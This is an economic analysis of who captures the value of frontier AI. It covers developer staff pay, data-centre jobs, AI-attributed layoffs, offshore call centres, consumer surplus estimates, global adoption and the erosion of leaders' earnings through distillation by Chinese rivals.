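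OpenAI had about 4,000 employees in late 2025 and gave them shares worth an average of $1.5 million per employee that year, according to the Wall Street Journal. That is about $6 billion in total, nearly half of OpenAI's 2025 revenue. *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026), citing the Financial Times, puts that revenue at $13 billion.

Both companies have their headquarters in San Francisco, and few of their jobs seem to be abroad. OpenAI's British subsidiary employed an average of 110 people in 2025, less than 3% of OpenAI's staff. They cost £258 million, or about £2.3 million each, according to the subsidiary's accounts as reported in *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (Ingham, 2026). Their pay benefits Britain, which also taxes it. Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, is the main exception to this concentration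 in California.

How much of the pay is rent depends on what the staff would earn otherwise. If only Anthropic disappeared, many of its researchers could earn about as much at OpenAI or Google. But the right comparison for AI's total value is a world without the whole frontier AI industry, where they would have to take ordinary software or university jobs. If those jobs pay $400,000, about 80% of the pay at Anthropic is rent, or $5 billion a year.

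### Building data centres and running them

Far more people build data centres than develop models. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports an estimate by Goldman Sachs economists that data centres had raised American construction employment by 319,000 since 2022. The estimate was 212,000 when Fortune reported it in June. Specialist contractors for non-residential buildings added 8,800 jobs in November 2026, when total American payrolls fell by 6,000.

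Goldman estimates the 319,000 by comparing employment in the trades that build data centres, such as electrical and air-conditioning contractors, with the trend in construction generally. The excess could include people who build chip factories or power lines. The method can also exaggerate the number of new jobs. When a worker leaves housebuilding for a data centre, employment rises in one group and falls in the other, so the gap widens although nobody has entered the industry.

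Press reports in late 2025 put the extra pay for data centre work at 25% to 30%. If each of the 319,000 workers earns $20,000 more than elsewhere, like the electrician in the example, their total gain would be $6.4 billion a year. Investment in AI hardware has grown by $697 billion a year since 2022, so that gain would be less than 1% of the extra spending.

Most data centre jobs are in construction and end when the building opens. Virginia's legislative auditors found in 2024 that a typical 250,000-square-foot data centre needed up to 1,500 workers at the peak of construction but employed only about 50 people full time once open, half of them contractors. When Meta announced a $10 billion site in Louisiana that year, it expected 5,000 construction workers at the peak and about 500 permanent jobs, or one permanent job for each $20 million. Builders can move from one site to the next as long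 as companies keep starting new ones, but a pause in investment would end many of the construction jobs within a year or two.

Industry forecasts are much higher. The American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta has helped fund, expects the boom to create 4.7 million temporary construction jobs and 697,000 permanent ones, according to Fortune (2026). At 50 people per building, 697,000 permanent jobs would require about 14,000 data centres, roughly three times as many as the United States has now. The forecast probably includes jobs at suppliers and local businesses, many of which would exist anyway.

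### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

Goldman counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. American employers lay off or dismiss about 1.7 million people in an ordinary month, so the layoffs attributed to AI are about 0.3% of all layoffs and dismissals over the period.

The count of AI layoffs depends entirely on what companies choose to announce. A company with falling sales may prefer to blame AI, since investors tend to prefer efficiency to weak demand. A company that cuts staff to pay for data centres may also cite AI, even if no software has taken over the work. Andy Challenger, whose firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas tracks layoff announcements, said in April that AI was replacing "the money for those roles", whether or not it was replacing the jobs.

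Challenger's monthly job-cut figures are too erratic to measure what AI can do. Employers cited AI for 38,579 planned cuts in May 2026, about 40% of all cuts that month, but for only 1,265 in October. AI did not become less capable over the summer, so the drop more likely reflects a few large employers announcing cuts in the spring and employers later giving different reasons for cuts. Economic conditions have now overtaken AI as the most commonly cited reason for cuts in 2026.

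The count also misses people whom companies never hire. Goldman's model of the industries most affected by AI put the net loss at about 11,000 jobs a month in June, including jobs that disappeared without a layoff. An August 2026 Stanford study, summarised in The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had grown more slowly in occupations exposed to AI, mainly because of weaker hiring. The study describes this as an early sign and does not claim that AI caused it.

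Evidence on AI and jobs across the whole economy is mixed. In late 2025 Goldman found no link between an industry's exposure to AI and its labour market, although companies that had discussed AI in connection with their workforce had cut job openings more sharply, as Fortune (2025) reported. A year later Goldman found a statistically significant link between greater use of AI in an industry and both weaker payroll growth and higher unemployment. Yale's Budget Lab found no clear relationship in June 2026. Any correlation could also have another cause, since technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and were likely to shrink afterwards.

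A layoff can have a lasting effect on pay. According to Goldman research reported in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026), displaced workers take about five weeks longer to find a job, and those aged 35 and over suffer most. If each of the 208,000 workers now earns $15,000 a year less, like the displaced employee in the first section, their combined loss is about $3.1 billion a year.

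### Call centres abroad

American AI also affects jobs in other countries, and call centres are the clearest case because companies can easily move the work. Worldwide call centre employment is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, according to Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026). It has fallen year on year in each of the last eight quarters, after rising in every earlier quarter since 2009. The decline began in rich countries. In the United States, the number of customer service representatives fell 3.7%, from 2,859,000 in 2023 to 2,753,000, according to official figures in the trade magazine Contact Center Pipeline (2026).

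According to Revelio, call centre employment in middle-income countries moved in line with other office work until ChatGPT appeared, then stalled or shrank while other office work kept growing. The timing fits AI chatbots as a cause, and the growth in other office work makes a general slowdown an unlikely explanation. Other changes specific to call centres could also explain the difference.

Figures from the Philippines seem to contradict this. The Straits Times reports that contact centre and business process companies there added about 60,000 workers in 2025, for a total of 1.68 million. *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* (Rogelberg, 2026) also describes rapid growth in overseas call centres. Both patterns could occur if companies close call centres in rich countries and move some of the remaining work to cheaper ones. The sources also differ, since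 the Philippine figure comes from an industry association and covers 2025, while Revelio builds its counts largely from online professional profiles and found the steepest fall in the most recent quarter.

Philippine employment might also have grown faster without AI. The industry has cut its 2028 target from 2.5 million workers to at most 2.14 million, although the old target was very ambitious and American proposals to discourage offshoring may be deterring clients. Rinehart's Senate testimony, *The Evidence on Generative AI and the American Economy* (2026), describes a study of 5,179 support agents in which an AI assistant raised the number of problems they solved per hour by 14%. The same workload then takes about 12% fewer hours, so employment falls unless lower costs attract enough new business.

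When workers abroad lose their jobs, they often end up earning less. Revelio finds that about half of the call centre workers who change jobs in these countries move into other customer service, sales or office work, usually for lower pay. Only 10.8% move into technical support, software and similar jobs, where median pay is 7% to 13% higher.

These losses reduce the world's gain without reducing the American part of it. If an American bank replaces call centre staff in Manila with an AI service, the bank keeps the saving and the Philippines bears the loss. The United States' capture share rises, although the Americans involved gain no more than they would have if the workers had easily found equally good jobs.

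In dollars, though, most of the potential losses are in rich countries. *The Jagged Global Economy* (Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that office and professional work makes up 61% of jobs and 74% of wages in the United States, compared with 14% of jobs and 30% of wages in India. The study measures how much working time AI could save, which may or may not lead to job losses. Some American losses would also reach poorer countries by reducing the money migrants send home. These payments equal about a quarter of GDP in Honduras, Guatemala and El Salvador, and more than 80% of them come from the United States.

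### How much jobs add to the American share

The table puts the American gains and losses together.

| Group | People | Assumed change in yearly pay | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic staff (first half of 2026) | 3,200 | +$1.55 million | +$5.0 billion |
| OpenAI staff (2025) | 4,000 | +$1.5 million | +$6.0 billion |
| Extra construction workers | 319,000 | +$20,000 | +$6.4 billion |
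| Workers in layoffs attributed to AI | 208,000 | −$15,000 | −$3.1 billion |

For OpenAI, the table counts share awards as rent and salaries as what staff could earn elsewhere. It leaves out AI staff at Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and including them would raise the gains considerably. It also leaves out people whom companies never hired because of AI, and including them would raise the losses. The losses would equal the $17.4 billion of gains if about 1.2 million Americans were each $15,000 a year worse off. That is nearly six times the number in Goldman's count, but less than 1% of the workforce.

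The pay of AI developers' staff is a substantial part of what the United States earns from producing AI. The economic rent in that pay is about $15 of every $100 that Anthropic spends, compared with about $31 of operating profit for the cloud provider and Nvidia in the earlier breakdown. Foreign shareholders own some of that profit, whereas most of the staff live in the United States.

Pay is a much smaller share of AI's total value if customers gain much more from AI than they spend on it. In the earlier example of a $100 sale to a French firm, where the world gained $260, $15 of rent in the pay of the developer's staff would be about 6% of that gain. Unlike this pay, the income that workers lose isn't limited by the price of the AI that replaces them, and can far exceed it.

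## How much of the benefit goes to users, and in which countries?

As of July 2026, American users were gaining about $183 billion a year from AI chatbots, according to Stanford-led surveys, many times what consumers pay for them. No comparable survey seems to cover the rest of the world, but rough scaling suggests that Americans receive about a fifth of the world's consumer surplus, the value to users beyond what they pay. Americans' share of the gains to businesses is probably larger, though there is much less evidence on those gains.

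### What Americans would want for giving up AI

Most people who use chatbots pay nothing for them, so prices are a poor guide to what the tools are worth. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in exchange for a payment. The offers were hypothetical, and each person saw one, chosen at random from $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 and $500.

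The researchers kept 1,491 answers from July 2025 and 1,908 from March 2026. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and matched the samples to the American population by age, gender and ethnicity. Only people who had used AI were eligible.

The amount people say they would accept to give up a paid AI tool measures consumer surplus directly, because they would also stop paying for the tool. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* explains that a subscriber who would accept $50 has already allowed for the $20 fee they would save.

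Since each person answered about only one amount, the researchers fitted a curve to all the answers. For a payment of p dollars:

share of users who accept = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(α + β ln p))

Here α reflects how willing people are to accept a payment in general, and β reflects how much a larger payment increases that willingness. The median value is the payment that half of users would accept. The researchers calculate the mean by adding up the share of users who would refuse each amount from $0 to $500. They then multiply the mean by 12 months and by the number of users, which comes from a separate survey.

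| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean value per user per month | $98.00 | $124.50 |
| Median value per user per month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| Users aged 18 to 64 | 98.8 million | 115.3 million |
| Consumer surplus per year | $116.2 billion | $172.3 billion |

A third survey in July 2026 raised the total to $183 billion. The value per user had fallen slightly since March, so the increase came from growth in the number of users.

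The median value that regular users placed on AI was $36.90 a month higher than for infrequent users. Using AI at work added $9.10. People valued AI about the same whether they used ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, which suggests that the typical user could switch fairly easily. If so, no single developer can raise its prices much.

### How much depends on a few enthusiastic users

The mean value in March 2026 was about eleven times the median. If every user valued AI at the median, the American total would be about $16 billion a year. The mean is the right figure for a total, since some people value a service much more than others. But the gap shows that a minority of users account for most of the $172 billion, and the survey measures their valuations least accurately.

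The published mean and median imply a β of about 0.41, which is enough to redraw the curve and change the highest value it counts.

| Highest monthly value counted | Mean per user | American total per year |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | $64 | $89 billion |
| $500 (the study's choice) | $124.50 | $172 billion |
| $1,000 | $201 | $279 billion |

Nearly half of the mean therefore comes from values between $200 and $500, a range in which the researchers tested only the two endpoints. The curve falls so slowly that the mean would be infinite without a cap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their cap conservative because 12% of people refused $500. The redrawn curve predicts that 17% to 18% would refuse $500, so it seems to overstate the number of very high values below the cap. However, the cap also leaves out any values above it.

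People may also answer differently when no money is at stake. Someone who refuses a hypothetical $100 might accept $100 in cash. People also usually want more to give up something they have than they would pay to get it, so the survey gives a higher figure than a question about buying AI would. The estimate could also be too low, because a year without AI could harm someone more than twelve times as much as a month without it, and the user count leaves out everyone over 64.

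The number of users is uncertain. The study relies on a survey in which 56% of adults said they used generative AI in late 2025. Microsoft's estimate for the United States, based on data from its own products, is 33% for the second quarter of 2026. At 33%, the March total would be about $102 billion, although the people Microsoft misses probably use AI lightly and place a low value on it.

The paper probably overstates how fast the total grew. Its July 2025 estimate uses a 48% usage rate from February of that year, although the same source gives 55% for August. With the August rate, the 2025 total would be about $133 billion, and the rise to March 2026 would be 29% instead of 48%. The paper also gives two figures for the 2025 median, $3.39 in its table and $2.27 in its text, but this doesn't affect the totals, which use the mean.

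Totals like these can look odd beside the median user's valuation, as an earlier estimate shows. In a newspaper article quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025), Collis and Brynjolfsson put American consumer surplus from AI at $97 billion for 2024. In a small survey that December, the median user would have accepted 52 cents to give up AI for a month.

### What the comparison with revenue shows

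Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare American users' $172 billion benefit with the $14.2 billion in worldwide consumer revenue that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft received in 2025, and conclude that consumers keep most of the gain. On these figures, American users receive 92% of the combined total. The other 8% is revenue, most of which goes on costs, so the result fits Nordhaus's finding that innovators keep about 2.2% of the value of their innovations.

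Using the median instead of the mean lowers users' share to 53%. The revenue figure is also out of date, because it comes from a forecast that the research company Gartner published in July 2025 and sales have grown greatly since. Anthropic alone took $6.9 billion from subscriptions in the first nine months of 2026, though some of those subscribers were businesses.

The comparison doesn't show how much of the benefit business customers keep. It uses a survey of individuals and consumer sales, but most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses. The two groups also overlap, because 49% of the people surveyed used AI for work. An employee who refuses $100 may be thinking partly of how AI helps at work, and some of that benefit goes to the employer. Adding the $172 billion to a full estimate of business gains would therefore count some of the benefit twice.

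### Where the users are

About 18.8% of the world's working-age people used generative AI in the second quarter of 2026, according to Microsoft figures in 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). The United States ranked twenty-first at 33.0%. Singapore reached 64.3%, and Ireland, France and Norway were close to 50%. The United Arab Emirates led with 73.3%, according to the Thai news site RYT9 (2026). 凤凰网 gives 70.1% for the Emirates, which is the first-quarter figure in Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026).

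Use was lower in the Global South, at 16.2%, than in the Global North, at 28.8%. The gap widened slightly in percentage points from the first quarter, but use grew at about the same rate in both groups.

Microsoft counts anyone aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during the quarter. It estimates this number from activity on its own software, adjusting for each country's devices, internet access and population. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) notes that the data are weakest for Russia, Iran and parts of China. The weak data for China could make a large difference to the worldwide total. Microsoft's rates imply about one billion users worldwide, but EMARKETER's *Worldwide GenAI Adoption Forecast 2026* projects 2.39 billion monthly users, including 546 million in China.

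Americans are a small share of the world's AI users but a large share of its paying customers.

| What is measured | American share |
|---|---|
| People who use AI, from Microsoft's rates | 7% |
| Visitors to ChatGPT (October 2026) | 18% |
| Use of the Claude consumer service (2025) | 22% |
| Microsoft's revenue from all products (year to June 2025) | About half |
| Anthropic's revenue (2025) | Nearly two-thirds |

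The ChatGPT figure, from the marketing company Airefs, is only a rough guide. It puts India second with 10.4%. TechRepublic's *India Hits 100M Weekly ChatGPT Users, Becoming OpenAI’s Second-Largest Market* reports a similar proportion from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who said that India had 100 million of about 800 million weekly users.

*Where people use Claude AI the most* (Wanyoike, 2026) reports figures from Anthropic's own usage index. India again ranked second, with 7.2% of Claude use, followed by Brazil, Japan and South Korea with 3.7% each. This matches Anthropic's 2025 statement that nearly 80% of consumer use was outside the United States.

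Claude use per person is highest in small, rich countries. In 2025, people in Singapore used it 4.6 times as much as expected from the country's population, and people in Canada 2.9 times, according to Anthropic. The figures for India and Nigeria were 0.27 and 0.2. Tarre (2026) reports in *Australia tops Claude usage per capita, Anthropic says* that Australia was in first place by July 2026, at more than six times.

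Anthropic earned almost seven times as much per unit of consumer use in the United States as abroad. Most of the difference probably comes from American businesses, whose automated use doesn't appear in the consumer figures, though Americans may also be more willing to pay. Revenue can also overstate the American share of final use. If an American software company builds Claude into a product and sells it in Germany, Anthropic presumably records an American sale. Sacra reports that five customers supplied about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so a few such companies could shift the figures noticeably.

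### Scaling the American figure to the world

Without a worldwide survey, the American figure can be scaled up using the number of users abroad and a guess about what AI is worth to them:

world surplus = American surplus × (1 + n × v)

Here n is the number of foreign users for each American user, and v is the value of AI to an average foreign user relative to an American one. Microsoft's rates imply that n is about 13 and that roughly a quarter of foreign users live in the Global North and the rest in the Global South.

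It is much harder to estimate v. Suppose average income is 50% of the American level in the rest of the Global North and 8% in the Global South. If people value AI in proportion to their income, v is 0.19. If the value they place on it rises only with the square root of income, so that someone with a quarter of the income values AI half as much, v is 0.39. If everyone values AI equally, v is 1.

The table applies these assumptions to the American total of $183 billion for July 2026. For comparison, it also divides the gain in proportion to use and to revenue.

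| How the gain is divided between countries | World total per year | American share |
|---|---|---|
| Equally among users | $2.5 trillion | 7% |
| By the square root of income | $1.1 trillion | 16% |
| By visits to ChatGPT | $1.0 trillion | 18% |
| By use of Claude | $850 billion | 22% |
| In proportion to income | $630 billion | 29% |
| In proportion to Anthropic's revenue | $280 billion | 65% |

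The first and last rows are extremes. A student in Lagos is unlikely to demand $124.50 a month to stop using a chatbot, since many people there earn less than that. Allocating the gain by revenue assigns almost none of it to the hundreds of millions of people who use free versions.

Research on older digital services supports the middle rows. In a 2023 study of ten popular services in 13 countries, Brynjolfsson, Collis and others found that people in poorer countries valued the services at a larger share of their income. In a later presentation, Collis concludes that digitization reduces inequality in welfare between countries. If AI is similar, its value rises more slowly than income, and the American share is between 16% and 29%. The two measures of use also fall in that range, so about a fifth is a reasonable central guess.

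Using EMARKETER's count of 2.39 billion users would reduce the three income-based shares by a quarter to a third. But nearly a quarter of those users are in China, where OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services and most people use Chinese models. Excluding users in China would raise the American share again, and is the better way to calculate the value of American models alone.

The share is more reliable than the total. Using the median-based American figure of $16 billion would make every world total in the table about eleven times smaller but leave the shares unchanged. The shares would change only if the survey exaggerates American valuations more than a similar survey would exaggerate foreign ones.

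### What businesses gain

A business can gain from AI that saves very little time. Sacra lists a standard seat on Claude's team plan at $20 a month. For an employee who costs $100,000 a year, the seat adds 0.24% to that cost, so it pays for itself if it saves six minutes in a 40-hour week. A $100 premium seat has to save about half an hour.

Studies have found much larger gains on particular tasks, such as the 14% improvement in customer support mentioned earlier. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave professionals short writing tasks in 2023, and those with ChatGPT finished about 40% faster and produced better work. In an experiment led by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua that year, consultants with GPT-4 finished 12% more tasks and worked 25% faster. But on a task chosen to be beyond the model's ability, they were less likely than consultants without it to reach the right answer.

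The savings look smaller over a whole job. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records of their pay and hours for 2023 and 2024. They found that workers who used chatbots saved about 3% of their time, but they could rule out effects of more than 1% on average pay or hours. For the $100,000 employee, 3% is worth $3,000 a year, about twelve times the price of a standard seat. The employer receives that value only if the employee uses the saved time for something useful. Current models can complete whole projects that the chatbots of 2024 could not, so these results probably understate what AI can save now. The seat price may also understate what businesses pay, because customers usually pay for such projects by the token.

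Spending by Anthropic's customers also suggests that they gain. According to Sacra, existing customers were spending about nine times as much in September 2026 as a year earlier. Businesses wouldn't normally increase spending that fast unless they expected to get more than they paid, although some may still be experimenting. The increase doesn't measure how much they gain.

Price cuts give a small but more direct measure of the benefit to users. Anthropic estimates that lower prices reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, money that stayed with its customers. If those customers were spread across countries as they were in 2025, customers abroad kept more than $200 million of it.

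A developer can try to take back some of this gain by competing with its own customers. Anthropic did this when it launched Claude for Legal, which reviews contracts. Sacra notes that Spellbook, a Canadian company that uses AI models to sell the same service, responded by moving much of its model spending to OpenAI. As long as several good models are available, a developer that competes with its customers can lose sales.

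The firm that uses AI may not keep the gain either. If one accounting firm cuts its costs with AI, its owners earn more. Once its competitors do the same, the firms are likely to lower their fees, which passes the gain to their clients. When an American firm exports its services, some of that gain goes to clients abroad.

The United States therefore probably receives a larger share of business gains than of consumer surplus. If businesses everywhere gain the same amount for each dollar they spend on AI, the revenue figures for Anthropic and Microsoft suggest that the American share of business gains is between a half and two-thirds. Resale and exports would lower it somewhat.

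### Does adoption matter more than invention?

Some economists and political scientists argue that a country's gain from a new technology depends mainly on how widely it uses the technology, and much less on whether it invented it. They argue that anyone in most countries can buy the same AI model at about the same price on the day it comes out. If developers keep only a small part of the value, most of the gain goes to countries whose people and businesses use the models well.

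Good historical evidence supports this view. Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn (2010) studied the spread of 15 technologies across 166 countries and found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention. Differences in adoption accounted for at least a quarter of the differences in income per person. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding argues that although Japan led the world in consumer electronics and memory chips in the 1980s, the United States gained more from the computer age because it spread computing through the rest of its economy.

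Microsoft's *United States AI adoption shows steady growth, but distribution remains uneven* takes a similar view, contrasting American leadership in AI innovation with the country's rank of twenty-first in use. The contrast is real, although Microsoft has an interest in wider adoption because it sells AI products.

Singaporeans use AI at a higher rate than Americans. If they value it as much as Americans do, the survey's mean valuation implies that their wider use gives them about $470 more consumer surplus per working-age resident each year. To match that, the United States would need about $100 billion a year of extra income from producing AI, which is close to the combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI at their latest quarterly rate. With the median valuation, the United States would need less than $10 billion a year, and it probably already earns more than that. Whether Singapore's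 wider use outweighs US income from production therefore depends largely on a few very high valuations in the survey.

### Reasons to doubt the adoption argument

Rankings of AI use may partly reflect income. Anthropic finds that income per person explains much of the difference in use between countries. Rich countries have more office workers, better internet access and more people who can afford a subscription. A poor country that persuaded more people to try a chatbot wouldn't necessarily benefit as Singapore does.

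A count of users also gives a person who asks for one recipe the same weight as a programmer who uses AI all day. OpenAI's *Ending the capability overhang* finds that ChatGPT uses three times as much computation on reasoning per user in leading countries as in lagging ones. But the pattern doesn't follow income closely. Paying users in India use OpenAI's coding tool about three times as much as the global median, according to OpenAI's *How India uses ChatGPT*.

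Access to frontier models isn't guaranteed. Anthropic already restricts its Mythos models to approved users in cybersecurity and the life sciences. If the American government reserved the strongest models for American companies, even for six months, foreign businesses could lose customers to American rivals before having a chance to adopt those models. Countries that only use AI can't prevent such a restriction, though they can turn to other suppliers.

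The argument also depends on AI staying cheap relative to the value it creates. Users keep nearly all the gain from a $20 subscription, but in Wossnig's simulation of an automated Britain, a large part of the gain goes to the AI's foreign owner. Britain in that simulation uses AI as heavily as any country could, yet it would be much better off if it also owned the company that supplies the AI.

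## How quickly do foreign imitators erode the leader's earnings?

On most measures from 2026, the best Chinese models are three to eight months behind the best American ones. Competition from them has probably done more to lower prices and raise research costs than to take sales from American developers. In the simple model below, shortening a developer's lead from 18 months to six cuts the earnings from a new AI model by 40% to 89%, depending on how quickly sales grow and what happens once rivals catch up.

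### Five ways a capability spreads

A fast follower is a developer that reaches a given capability soon after the leader, usually at lower cost. It can get there by several routes:

- **Published research.** Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in a 2017 paper. OpenAI and the main Chinese developers have all built on it for free.
- **Movement of staff.** People take know-how with them when they change jobs, as Anthropic's founders did when they left OpenAI. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports that the flow of AI talent to the United States has fallen by 89%, so more know-how may now build up elsewhere.
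- **Independent rediscovery.** When OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, other teams learned that training a model to reason at length worked, and DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. China has dozens of capable developers, according to Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, which raises the chance that one of them will find the same method.
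- **Cheaper computing.** Chips and training methods both improve. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho and colleagues estimate that the computing needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a $1 billion training run would cost about $350 million a year later, even if chips got no cheaper.
- **Distillation.** A developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one.

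Some of these routes depend on the leader continuing to advance. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) distinguish the capabilities China develops with its own computing, talent and data from those it derives from the United States, for example through distillation or smuggled chips. A company that relies mainly on distillation can follow closely but will struggle to overtake the leader, because it needs a better model to learn from.

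### How distillation works

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. In the original form of distillation, which Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described in 2015, a "student" model learns to match all of a "teacher" model's probabilities. Customers of a closed model usually see only its finished text, so a developer has to collect the teacher's answers to many questions, discard the bad ones and adjust the student until it assigns a high probability to the rest.

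Imitators can train a model on a small number of examples. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from o1, translated them and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train an Alibaba model.

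Distillation is cheap because copying a good answer costs much less than finding one. A developer training a model by trial and error may pay for a hundred attempts at a hard problem before one succeeds, while an imitator pays for one good answer. The imitator also avoids the cost of the leader's failed experiments.

When it released R1 in January 2025, DeepSeek compared two ways of training the same mid-sized model. The model scored 72.6% on a mathematics competition when trained on R1's answers, a method called distillation, and 47.0% when trained by trial and error. R1 itself scored 79.8%, so distillation closed most of the gap between the trial-and-error version and R1.

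A model trained to imitate a leader's model learns only from the answers the imitator collects. In 2023 Arnav Gudibande and colleagues found that models trained to imitate ChatGPT copied its style well enough to impress human raters, but hardly improved at getting facts right or at tasks missing from their training examples. Several developers also hide most of their models' reasoning, which would be the most useful part to copy. An imitator must also train or obtain a strong model of its own and find enough computing power to serve its customers.

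### Accusations of distillation

OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. DeepSeek later wrote that it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's answers, although some web pages in its data contained them.

The accusations became broader in 2026. In February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of prompting Claude more than 16 million times to improve their own models. In June, it accused people connected with Alibaba of the largest such campaign it knew of. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, summarises both accusations. In September, the National Security Agency and other US agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation, according to *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (EconoTimes,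 2026). Later that month, OpenAI accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation, according to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026).

Chinese replies mostly defend distillation. Tian Feng, a former head of research at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, told the Global Times that it is common across the industry and that Anthropic wants to "kick away the ladder". AsiaOne reports that Chinese officials made a similar defence to American officials in July, and that they said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no firm commitments. In September China warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models, according to *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026). Distillation is not in itself illegal, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict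 using their models' output to build competing models.

Nobody has measured how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying that engineering, algorithms, data and model design had also contributed. One hint that distillation matters is that the founder of ByteDance, which owns TikTok, reportedly banned distillation of rival models in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*).

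The sums involved are small compared with Anthropic's computing bill, which was $8.9 billion for the first half of 2026. If each of the 16 million exchanges produced 2,000 tokens at $25 per million, the answers cost about $800,000. Answers ten times as long would have cost $8 million.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

Researchers usually measure the lag by giving models the same tests and counting the months between an American model reaching a score and a Chinese model matching it. The research organisation Epoch AI does this with an index that combines many benchmarks. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used its own set of benchmarks for NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026). EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) gives the most recent figure, from an index launched in October.

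| Source | Comparison | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Leading Chinese and American models | 2023 to late 2025 | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) |
| NIST | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and closed models | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| EconoTimes | Kimi K3.1 Pro and one American model | Late 2026 | 93 days |

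The four-month figure compares open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed ones, regardless of country. It is still informative about China because most of the best open-weight models are Chinese. A Mozilla report also puts Chinese open-weight models four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The 93-day figure probably understates Moonshot's lag, since Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 to 47 on a separate index, still 11 to 12 points behind the leading closed models.

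Estimates of how far Chinese models lag behind American ones can differ by months depending on the method. Suppose American models score 150 in January and 160 in July, and a Chinese model scores 155 in October. The lag is nine months counting from the January model and three counting from the July model. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 prefers to fit a smooth line through each country's scores, which would give a lag of about six months in this example.

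Some reports instead give the gap as a percentage, which doesn't convert directly into months, and these figures vary even more. The Next Web cites a gap of 2.7% from Stanford's 2026 AI Index. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence's estimates of 9% in May and 6% in June. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3%.

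The lag may be growing, because the United States tightened its chip restrictions again in November. Ahmed (2026) writes in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. EconoTimes reports that the next model from the Chinese developer Z.AI, expected in November, may not appear until 2027.

### Lag on tests and lag in the market

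An imitator can match the leader on a benchmark long before it is as useful to customers, partly because small differences in accuracy compound over a long task. If the leader's model gets each step right 95% of the time and the imitator's 92%, the leader's model completes 60% of ten-step tasks without an error and the imitator's 43%.

The gap can also be much larger in one skill than in the average. When British and American government institutes tested the hacking ability of Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026, it scored 32.2%, compared with an average of 76.2% for the top American models (Shen 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Even after a foreign model catches up, a company may need months to approve the new supplier and adapt its software. The lag on benchmarks can therefore understate the commercial lag.

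The time an imitator takes to catch up can also overstate how long the leader's earnings last. Many customers don't need the best model, so they can switch as soon as an imitator is good enough for their work, even if it never catches up. A company that uses AI to sort invoices, for example, might already have been satisfied with last year's best model. The leader may also cut its prices before an imitator arrives to keep customers.

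### Falling prices

The price of a fixed level of capability has fallen very fast. Stanford's 2025 AI Index tracked the price of the cheapest model that could match GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, on a test of general knowledge. That price fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024, or about 19-fold a year. A 2025 analysis by Epoch AI found that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance, with a median of 50-fold.

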